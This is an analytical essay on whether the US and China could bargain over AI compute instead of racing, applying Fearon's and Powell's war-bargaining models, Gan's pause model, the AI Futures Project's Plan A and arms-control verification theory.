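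One way to pay in advance is escrow, in which a third party holds assets until the parties have kept their promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a version in which the United States would get its assets back if it respected its rivals' sovereignty and forfeit them otherwise. For this to work, the assets would have to be worth more than an aggressive government could gain by breaking its word. The proposal also has few precedents.

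Even a very large payment might not compensate the losing state for being at its rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first and treat that position as among the worst possible outcomes. The loser would keep the payment only as long as the winner let it, so a larger sum would not remove its dependence on the winner's promise.

Linking issues looks more practical, because it can offer governments things they want now. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests making access to new chips and large cloud services conditional on meeting safety and security standards, and also offering early access to the commercial benefits of AI. In the same volume, Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence, argues that such rewards work best when they continue over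 time and stop if the recipient misbehaves. A country that depends on imported chips would lose a lot each year by breaking such a deal. The supplier would lose less, and almost nothing if it came to dominate.

The choice of issue matters too. Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips that a concession over it, meant to compensate one side for the odds in the AI contest, could also change those odds, like the strategic territory in Fearon's article. Taiwan may therefore be less suitable for a larger bargain between the United States and China than its importance to both would suggest.

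Two states cannot share a decisive military advantage by taking turns if the first to hold it can keep it indefinitely. Suppose they agreed that A would lead in AI until 2030 and B after that. When 2030 came, A could stay ahead. If B could reliably take over, then A's advantage was never decisive, so alternation works only where the prize was divisible to begin with. A lottery would avoid a handover, but the loser would still have to accept the result.

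The two states might instead build superintelligence together. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy and colleagues put forward in 2023. Even if the system itself were not easy to split 50:50, the owners could easily split the votes over it equally, and a veto for each state would let either block the system's use against the other.

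But the machines have to be somewhere, and whoever guards them could seize them. A faction inside the project could also copy the model. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman worry about within a country would arise here too, since a small staff would run a system stronger than the armies of the states that owned it. Joint ownership replaces the problem of dividing the prize with the problem of guarding it. That may be an improvement, because governments have experience guarding dangerous things, but a formal veto would not stop a state that had already seized the building.

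Sharing the benefits of AI is easier than sharing control. A new medicine can help patients in both countries, and governments can divide tax revenue as finely as they like. Rendall and colleagues note that rapid growth might ease tensions and that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, though they also warn that an AI-driven technological revolution could be profoundly destabilising. Abundance would do much more to ease disputes over wealth than to reassure a government that feared invasion or overthrow, because security depends on how its power compares with its rival's. If both states became ten times richer but one could disarm the other at will, the weaker state would still be insecure.

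So side payments and linkage could help a good deal if the advantage were large but limited, and much less if it left the winner free to take everything back.

### Whether AI can cancel nuclear deterrence

Thirty years later, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon questions whether AI would offer such a prize at all. He argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from its vulnerability to nuclear attack. He uses "AGI" broadly, to cover everything from current models to superintelligence.

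Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weak state can make invasion too dangerous. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon judges its regime quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger nuclear arsenal but has not been able to force the regime to give up its weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which states bid by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

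To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work only about 37 per cent of the time. The defender could make the attack harder still with cheap decoys.

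Nuclear forces already keep much of their equipment disconnected from outside networks, which makes a cyberattack harder, and they could disconnect more. Fearon expects that cutting off communications would disable weapons only temporarily. An enemy could confuse a missile shield with decoys and missiles that change course, or go around it. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels long distances on its own, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

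If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons guarantee the loser of an AI race a minimum share of what is at stake. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each state is guaranteed 40 per cent and the AI contest decides only the remaining 20 per cent. With a 60:40 split of chips and m at 10, A would still win the contest 98 per cent of the time, but its expected share of the whole would be about 60 per cent. The outcome can therefore be divisible even when the contest is very steep, as long as the states are not staking everything on it.

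*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite assumption in a formal model of the AGI race, in which the leader dominates completely and the second state gets close to zero. The paper compares this race with a nuclear first strike, which costs I and either wins a prize V, with probability π, or fails and causes damage D. The strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 1 and D at 10, the prize must be worth more than 12 if the strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, and more than 100 if it has a 10 per cent chance. The ability to retaliate keeps π low and so discourages the strike. The model's AGI race has no such deterrent, because the leader dominates completely. Fearon's chapter rejects that premise, since the second state would still have its missiles.

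Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he sets out. He allows that AI could help a state seize territory that is less vital to its rival, and that it could give China an edge in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. He has no answer to AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His countermeasures, such as building decoys and changing submarine patrols, also take several years, while the argument for a decisive advantage depends on a sudden leap. The attacker faces delays too, because even a brilliant weapon design requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before it can be used.

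Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle in advance whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. Speculating about it, they write, might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon responds to this sort of claim that if we allow AI any power consistent with physics, we can no longer reason about policy. Racing would make no sense either, Fearon argues, since no government could safely be trusted with an AI that powerful. This is a fair objection to people who cite unlimited AI powers as a reason to race, but it does not show that such powers are impossible. Rendall and colleagues point out, when discussing loss of control, that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

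On the available evidence, Fearon has the better case for any AI whose abilities we can describe. He draws on known weapons, the laws of physics and eighty years of nuclear history, while the case for a decisive advantage depends on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated.

### How far ahead one state could get

A decisive advantage also requires a long enough lead. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They cite Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which compete well with Western ones despite American export controls. They also expect companies to announce most breakthroughs in order to sell them. Even a state that did get ahead would not know how large its lead was or how long it would last, so it would have less reason to gamble on it.

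Vaynman and Volpe present this as an assumption of their analysis. The assumption would fail if governments took over the leading projects and classified them, or if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months became decisive.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds reasons why a rival might not let the gap open. With current security, they argue, AI companies cannot stop a determined state from stealing their models. A rival could also sabotage a data centre or attack it directly, which might halt development there almost at once. In bargaining terms, theft narrows the gap and so lowers m. Sabotage and attack increase the losses from racing, which widens the bargaining range but makes failed talks more dangerous.

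### What would settle the question

The view that the prize can't be divided would be more plausible if two states had similar stocks of chips but their AI systems grew steadily further apart in capability, especially once AI was doing most of the research. It would also be more plausible if a leading state kept its best models secret and prevented their theft for years. The most important nuclear evidence would be a navy that could track nearly all of a rival's submarines continuously, despite decoys and changes in their patrols.

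The opposite view, that the prize can be divided, would gain support if followers kept catching up within months, or if cheap decoys kept defeating AI-assisted sensors. It would also gain support if a state with far better AI failed over a long period to force a nuclear-armed rival to give up something vital, as the United States has failed to do with North Korea.

The most direct evidence for a decisive advantage would come only when a state used one, and a disarming first strike cannot be rehearsed. Governments will therefore have to negotiate based on their beliefs. Mueller argues that these beliefs matter more for stability than what the technology can actually do, and *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a rival unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible should be easier to reassure. But two governments may not share the same doubts. If Washington expected a steep contest and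 Beijing a gradual one, Beijing might see a 60:40 split in Washington's favour as poor but tolerable, while Washington would see any move towards 50:50 as giving up a near-certain victory.

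## The view that the obstacle is commitment, not indivisibility

Fearon thought that if the military prize were all or nothing, there could, at least in principle, be no settlement that two states both preferred to war. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), replies that such a settlement always exists, and that the hard part is getting the states to keep it.

### The lottery both sides would prefer

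A war over a prize that can't be split is already a lottery, but one in which both sides lose something by fighting. In the example from Fearon's model, A wins with probability 0.6 and each state loses 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Suppose the two states instead draw a ball from an urn holding six balls for A and four for B, and the winner takes the whole prize. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is 0.1 more for each than war. The odds don't have to match those of war. Any draw that gives A a chance between 50 and 70 per cent leaves both better off than fighting. This is the same bargaining range as before, measured in chances instead of shares.

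The loser of the draw may still prefer to fight. If A wins, B has nothing and could expect 0.3 from a war. If B wins, A could expect 0.5 from one. Powell compares this with a contract dispute. Two companies can save the cost of a trial by going to an arbitrator, as long as their chances there are about the same as in court and the loser can't sue afterward. States have no court that can hold the loser to the result.

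He therefore drops indivisibility from the list of basic explanations for war and keeps two, private information and commitment problems. This change is useful because it leads us to ask what would make the loser of a draw accept the result, though a state that has just lost everything may fight whatever we call the problem. In the example, B gives up once A's chance of winning a war reaches 0.9, because B's remaining chance is then worth no more than the 0.1 it would lose by fighting. So if a prize makes its owner strong enough, the loser will accept the draw once the winner has the prize. A decisive advantage in AI would be such a prize. The dangerous period is between the draw and the day the winner's system is ready, when the loser can still attack.

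### When one side is growing stronger

Most of Powell's article is about intervals of this kind, when a state that expects to be weaker later may choose to fight now.

Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two years, and the winner of a war keeps it for whatever time remains. A rising state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war in the first year and a 0.9 chance in the second. War costs each side 0.1, and each year the rising state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the declining state fights at once, it has a 0.6 chance of winning both years' prizes, which is worth 1.2, or 1.1 after the cost of war. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize in the first year, worth 1. In the second year, its expected gain from war would be 0.1, the same as the cost, so it would accept an offer of nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, so it attacks in the first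 year.

If the rising state's chance of winning goes up only to 0.6, the declining state could still expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war in the second year, so the rising state has to offer it that much.

| Value to the declining state | Rival's chance rises to 0.9 | Rival's chance rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting in the first year | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Peace: most it can get in the first year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
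| Peace: what it can hold on to in the second year | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Peace: most it can get in total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

With the smaller rise, the rising state can offer its rival 0.8 in the first year and 0.3 in the second. The total equals the 1.1 the rival would expect from fighting. The rising state keeps 0.9, more than the 0.7 it would expect from an early war.

With the larger rise, the two states go to war because the rising state cannot commit to a very small concession. The declining state would keep the peace in return for all of the first year's prize and slightly more than a tenth of the second year's. The rising state would gladly agree to this in the first year, but nobody could make it hand over the second year's share. In this example, peace fails whenever the rising state's chance of winning a war goes above 0.8. The result also depends on who makes the offers. If the declining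 state could make the last offer, it would keep 0.2 of the prize in the second year and there would be no war.

Powell's own version has infinitely many periods, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the states care enough about the future, they fight when the rise in one side's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a sudden rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause war, but if it destroys half, no rise is large enough. A slow rise is safer than a fast one because the condition applies to the shift in power from one period to the next.

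A war over AI between nuclear powers would destroy so much that hardly any shift in power could justify it. Sabotaging a data centre would do far less damage, so a much smaller shift could make it attractive. Either Washington or Beijing might also see itself as the declining power. Washington could fear that China's industry will close the gap in chips, and Beijing could fear that export controls will widen it.

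### Bargaining over a source of power

A compute agreement could itself cause such a shift, because the chips a state gives up now affect its odds of winning a later war. Fearon studied this problem for land in a 1996 model that Powell sets out. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much it already holds. Each concession makes a state weaker and invites another demand, so we might expect it to refuse them all.

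Fearon found that the states never fight if small transfers of land change the odds of winning only slightly. One state keeps asking for a little more, and the other keeps yielding because each demand leaves it no worse off than war would. The process can break down where the odds jump, such as at a mountain pass that gives its owner a large military advantage. In Fearon's version, even a small jump can lead to war if the states are patient. Powell shows that this depends on how we model the losses from fighting. If war always destroys a fraction d of the prize, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) can lead to war, which is again about 11 percentage points when d is a tenth.

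Chips look more like open country than a mountain pass, because a state can hand them over, or forgo buying them, a few thousand at a time. Even in the contest formula with m at 10, shifting A's share of the chips by a tenth of a percentage point changes its chance of winning by only about one point. By Fearon's logic, the losing side should then keep making concessions instead of fighting. This would be peaceful, but a 60:40 split agreed by treaty might later become 70:30.

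A single shipment of chips could change a state's prospects abruptly, as gaining a mountain pass can, if it gave the state enough chips to set off an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems do the research that improves them and progress becomes extremely fast. Nobody knows how many chips that would take, or whether any such minimum exists. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that over a long pause, more and more companies and countries would gather enough chips and software to start an intelligence explosion.

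A stock of chips also differs from land in that it grows, so the balance of power under a compute agreement can change even if neither side gives anything up.

### How long a pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this growth affects a pause in which two countries stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips and doing safety research. The leader is six months ahead when the pause begins. Compute doubles every six months, but research has diminishing returns to compute, so their research capacity doubles every year. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes.

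The danger is a breakout, an advance beyond the agreed limit. In this model, one country makes that advance in secret. The other country's response window is the time it has to discover the breakout and restart its own programme before it is too late. If the follower cheats and the leader can restart immediately, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up. The gap between the two countries' AI stays the same throughout an honest pause, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips. The window therefore shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

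Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within that window. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out unanswered, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Compared with a race, a joint pause yields 1.5 more and an unanswered breakout 2.2 more. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, both race. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of discovery reaches 1 − 1.5/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

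Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At the model's baseline price, 1.5 buys inspections that would take 18 months on average to find a secret programme. These inspections need 6.89 months, the critical window, to have a 32 per cent chance of finding one. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring that would deter a breakout costs more than either country will pay.

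If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window drops to 3.45 months and the agreement can hold until month 31.8. By then so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart before a new breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.79 months, which is longer than the 12 months the follower needs to catch up even at the start, so the agreement never begins.

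| Change to Gan's example | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | month 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | never starts |

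On this model, a 50:50 split of chips is much harder to police than a lopsided one, though it may be the easiest ratio to defend as fair. In the last row, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The monitoring needed is inversely proportional to this window, so deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 ÷ 4.4). If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

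Giving the follower a larger stake in the outcome has the opposite effect from giving it more chips. The baseline assumes that each country would get half of the control over the future that is at stake in a race. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would fail in month 10.8. If the leader expected 45 per cent, the agreement could hold until month 25.7. This suggests that negotiators would do better to offer the follower more of what AI produces than more compute.

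Gan presents the calibration as illustrative. There is no evidence on how much governments value survival or control, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI. The dates it produces depend heavily on the inputs. In the underlying scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to respond to a breakout, and the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 28 per cent, the agreement would collapse almost at once.

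The model's standard for success is also low. Deterrence requires only that cheating brings no gain on average, so a government that cheated anyway would get away with it about 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would buy. On the other hand, the baseline treats a temporary lead by the follower as a serious loss, even though the leader in that run restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced systems first.

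The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute keeps growing, a country that breaks out later needs less time to catch up, whatever the other numbers turn out to be. A run cap alone therefore becomes harder to enforce every month. A stock cap would slow or stop this, though a cheater could still gain from better algorithms.

### Plan A and its hostages

*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project in July 2026, contains the most detailed published plan for maintaining such an agreement. The group recommends this plan, called Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040.

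Under Plan A, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan. They trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. hardlyworking1's blog post about the plan, *Executive summary*, adds that the whole world stops training new models while negotiators work out the permanent rules. Training then resumes under a common ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

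The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a state would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 per cent. That estimate is one of the less certain parts of the plan. In *additional research for plan a*, the team reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

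Plan A addresses the commitment problem by making progress reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained how in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side could also hold switches that disable the other's chips. If either broke the deal, its rival could destroy the new compute without killing anyone, and both would return roughly to where they were before the agreement. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction.

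The two-year example shows why this could work. The declining state attacked because its rival's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.4 to 0.9. If any breakdown of the deal returned that chance to 0.4, the declining state could expect 0.5 from a war in the second year, so peace could bring it as much as 1.5, compared with 1.1 from fighting at once. Even a partial reversal would be enough if it brought the rival's chance below 0.8.

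In practice the destruction would have to come very quickly. Forethought, a research organisation, calculates from the plan's figures that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A rival that needed several days to detect a violation might act too late. The cheater could also copy its models and algorithms out of a data centre before the missiles arrived, or land troops to defend the data centre.

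Even a state that could respond in time might choose not to. Forethought considers this the plan's most serious problem. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres in Mongolia, but it should then expect to lose its own in Canada. It can instead join the race and keep them. The plan also exposes chip factories and robots to destruction, because a country that kept them could soon rebuild its data centres. By the late 2030s these would make up most of both economies. Fear of retaliation, which is supposed to prevent strikes in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage the state that has kept the agreement from carrying out the strike needed to enforce it.

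In Gan's example, responding to a breakout is worth only 0.4 more to the responder than waiting, so the threat to respond would no longer be credible if responding brought an additional loss of that size. Losing most of its economy would surely be a bigger loss. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because carrying out its threat would take it from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. By 2040 the plan gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute, China 20 per cent and other countries 45 per cent, but the old chips that each country keeps in storage, safe from its rival, would be divided as compute was before the deal, at 80, 8 and 12 per cent.

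As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but any false alarm would then cause an economic catastrophe. It is also hard to reconcile with the principle that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite seizure, sabotage or a first strike. In Powell's terms, a peaceful bargain is possible only if the advantage of striking first is not too large. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the bargaining range disappears once a state's chance of winning is about 11 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when its rival does. Plan A is somewhat safer in this respect than Friedman implies. An American attack on the Chinese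 data centres in Canada would not destroy the missiles that China could fire at the data centres in Mongolia, so neither side could disarm the other by striking first. The risk returns if one side finds a way to protect its own data centres. Friedman also notes that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they are sovereign states with their own interests.

The text of the deal has gaps too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible and how to destroy it, but includes no procedures for making decisions. Two governments that disagreed about when to raise the capability ceiling could each accuse the other of breaking the agreement, and each would have data centres within the other's reach. The planners themselves put the probability of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

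A simpler remedy is to build fewer chips. Forethought leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add compute later if this went well, but it would be very hard to destroy data centres and factories that people had come to depend on. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, favours a similar version and guesses that restricting the supply of compute could by itself gain 15 to 30 years.

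This version would weaken the effect Gan describes and leave much less to destroy. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought thinks capability gained from more compute is probably safer, since developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read. A limit on chips still looks like the better starting point for a treaty meant mainly to keep two rivals from attacking or outrunning each other.

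### Sharing technology

A leader could also weaken its rival's reason to race by sharing what it knows. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager argue for pacts in which a state leading in AI shares its knowledge with followers in return for their staying out of the race. The title is an analogy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and inspects those that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

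Such a pact has commitment problems on both sides. The leader can't take knowledge back, so a follower could accept it and then start racing from closer behind. The follower might give up its own programme and then find that the leader had stopped sharing. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, and a pact that sped up this learning would shorten that time. If sharing closed the gap completely, any breakout would put the cheater ahead at once. Two equal countries could then sustain a pause only if a short lead was not decisive. If a decisive lead took the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause could hold until month 12.4.

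Plan A involves sharing on a very large scale, because companies must publish how they train their models. This helps outsiders spot dangerous practices, but Forethought points out that it also brings China level with the United States in algorithms. Destroying the data centres afterwards would restore the old balance of compute, but China would still have the knowledge it had gained.

The effect of sharing depends on what the leader shares. Gan's pause lasts longer if the follower is committed to matching the leader's safety research, because cooperation becomes less dangerous and so more valuable. In Gan's model, safety research never makes AI more capable, but in practice a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army. The leader could instead let the follower use the leader's finished AI systems on machines that the leader controls.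 The leader could then cut off a follower that cheated, but the follower would have to trust the leader not to cut it off for other reasons.

### Leaving the agreement

Many agreements end for reasons that have little to do with the weapons they cover. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026. A new president may also dislike a deal that an earlier one signed. Powell shows how this can happen even when a deal is good for the country. If confrontation improves a ruling faction's chances of staying in power, the faction may prefer it to a deal, accepting a smaller total benefit in return for a larger share.

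A permanent agreement has its own dangers. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state that had to pay for monitoring AI indefinitely could come to share that worry.

The two countries could limit these dangers by agreeing on an end date for the pause. In Gan's model, a breakout succeeds only if the follower catches up before the leader restarts. Catching up initially takes 12 months, so even an undetected programme could not overtake the leader during an 11-month pause. The countries could then renew the pause, but each renewal would have to be shorter than the last because catch-up time keeps falling. A secret programme from the first pause would also continue into the second, so inspectors would have to establish before each renewal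 that neither side had cheated. Shorter pauses also reduce the risk of catastrophe less. In Gan's simulations, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A joint pause of 12 months lowers this to 27 per cent, and one of 24 months to 7 per cent, provided that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI.

The parties could also promise to give notice before leaving. The notice period should be at least as long as the other side needs to restart its own programme. This protects against a government that leaves openly, but a cheater would not give notice.

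The hardest exit term concerns the chips each side takes with it. If a treaty moved the ratio of American to Chinese chips from today's 88:12 towards parity, leaving would become less attractive to the United States every year, which would give it a reason to leave early. The strength of that reason would depend on m, which measures how steeply a lead in chips raises the chance of prevailing. When m is 1, going from 88:12 to 60:40 lowers the American chance from 88 to 60 per cent. When m is 10, the same change lowers it only from near certainty to 98 per cent, and going on to 50:50 lowers it by another 48 points. If m is high, Washington could therefore agree to 60:40 at little risk, but for the same reason Beijing would gain almost nothing from it.

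## The view that rules should cover military uses instead of compute

Critics of a compute ratio want rules for what armed forces do with AI, with no limit on chips. Almost every part of the economy needs compute, so a treaty that rationed chips would restrict banks and hospitals along with armies. The critics compare compute to steel, which the naval treaties between the world wars left unrestricted even though they limited the battleships built from it.

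Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compare AI with the internal combustion engine and the digital computer. Both were general-purpose technologies that changed war by transforming what armies already had, so a treaty limiting engines would have been an odd way to limit tanks.

Suppose a country has 100 chips, its armed forces use 5, and a treaty halves the total to 50. The government can still give the armed forces their 5, so military use stays the same while civilian use falls from 95 chips to 45. The cut would affect the armed forces mainly through the models they borrow from civilian developers, who would have fewer chips for training. It would limit the armed forces directly only if they needed more than 50 chips, for example to run millions of copies of a model in a war.

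How much this counts against compute limits depends on what the limits are for. The example should convince someone who worries about AI in drones, but someone who fears superintelligence has less reason to be convinced, because that danger comes from the system itself, whatever its builders plan to do with it. A low run cap on everyone would avoid having to separate military from civilian AI, but it would also restrict the civilian uses that governments most want to keep.

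### Why states rarely limit their arms

Arms races cost both sides money, yet states seldom agree to stop them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this by a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that shows a state is keeping an agreement also exposes it to attack. To prove that it has only 100 missiles, a state may have to reveal where they are, and a rival could then destroy them.

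In Fearon's model, inspections of this kind change p, the chance that A wins a war. Suppose A's spending on an arms race is worth 0.05 of whatever it disputes with B. A treaty would save that money, but B's inspectors would learn enough about A's forces to cut p from 0.6 to 0.5. A would then expect to lose about 0.1 in later bargaining, twice what it saved, so it would rather keep racing. If the inspections lowered p by only 0.02, A would sign.

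This can prevent a deal even when both sides are honest and the weapons are easy to divide. Inspecting both sides equally may not solve the problem. If each side learns where the other's missiles are, their odds of winning may stay the same on average, but both have more to gain from striking first.

### Distinguishability and integration

A common explanation for why some weapons are hard to control is that the technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. But Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian use. They replace the dual-use label with two variables, each affecting one side of the trade-off between transparency and security.

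Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical properties: a warship differs visibly from a cargo ship, while some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.
- Development: some military products come from the same equipment and methods as civilian ones, and others need a separate production process.
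- Deployment: in the 1970s, American and Soviet civilian rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges.
- Speed of conversion: the longer a state needs to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the more time its rivals have to notice.

When distinguishability is low, a state can hide military work inside a civilian programme, and its rivals need more monitoring to catch it.

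Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Long-range rockets have low integration because they serve only to launch missiles and spacecraft. Ships have high integration, so an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also learn about other naval vessels and the yard's commercial work. This makes each visit a greater security risk.

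The theory can be pictured as two limits on inspectors' access. Inspectors need a minimum amount of access to catch cheating, and there is a maximum a state can allow before inspections endanger it. A deal requires the minimum to be below the maximum. Low distinguishability raises the minimum and high integration lowers the maximum, so a technology with both may leave no workable level of access. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

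To test the theory, they compiled a dataset of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. They tried to include every major type of weapon and weapon platform instead of a sample, and used case studies to rate each technology on both variables and trace how the variables affected negotiations.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: agreements, with many ways to verify them | Warships and aircraft: agreements, with limited inspections or national intelligence |
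| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements, with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

The nuclear case shows that states can often manage one of the two problems when it occurs without the other. Civilian and military nuclear programmes can look alike, so inspectors have to look closely, but states can accept this because the inspectors see little beyond the nuclear industry. Anti-satellite weapons had both problems, and the superpowers failed to limit them during the Cold War. Even a net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a device for capturing an enemy's satellite.

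The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on 24 cases that the researchers rated themselves. Integration may also be a proxy for usefulness. Governments badly want a technology that armies and companies use everywhere, and they might refuse to limit it even if inspections exposed no secrets. Vaynman and Volpe reply that this kind of explanation can't account for failures to limit weapons that both sides would have been better off without. They claim only that technology matters when other things are equal, not that it decides the outcome.

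### Why AI falls in the dead zone

AI scores badly on both variables. As Vaynman and Volpe note in their later chapter, the algorithms that run a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones. Judged by their four attributes, military and civilian AI are about as hard to tell apart as the two uses of any technology could be. A chip looks the same whatever it computes, developers train military and civilian models with much the same methods, and a data centre can serve an army hundreds of miles away. Converting from civilian to military use may take only as long as loading different software.

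AI is also spreading through the armed forces and the economy, so inspections could reveal military and commercial secrets. Inspectors checking what a model was for might see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces had deployed it. A rival could use this information to copy a company's products or find weaknesses in systems an army relied on.

The argument is weaker against a cap on all compute. Inspectors who only count chips don't need to know whether a bank or an air force uses them, so low distinguishability matters much less. Integration still matters, since the inspectors would have to enter buildings that serve both. Under such a cap, compute is more like warships, which states did manage to limit, than like cyber weapons. How close the comparison is depends on whether inspectors can count chips without learning what they do, which several technical proposals aim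 to make possible.

### The case against counting anything

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject even this. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, they call it a "category error" to apply the count-and-cap methods of arms control to AI. The same model can do legal work, write scam emails and help a biologist with proteins in a single day, and an inspector would see no difference. States compete over chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings. According to an end note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article, using ideas from a conversation with one of the two authors.

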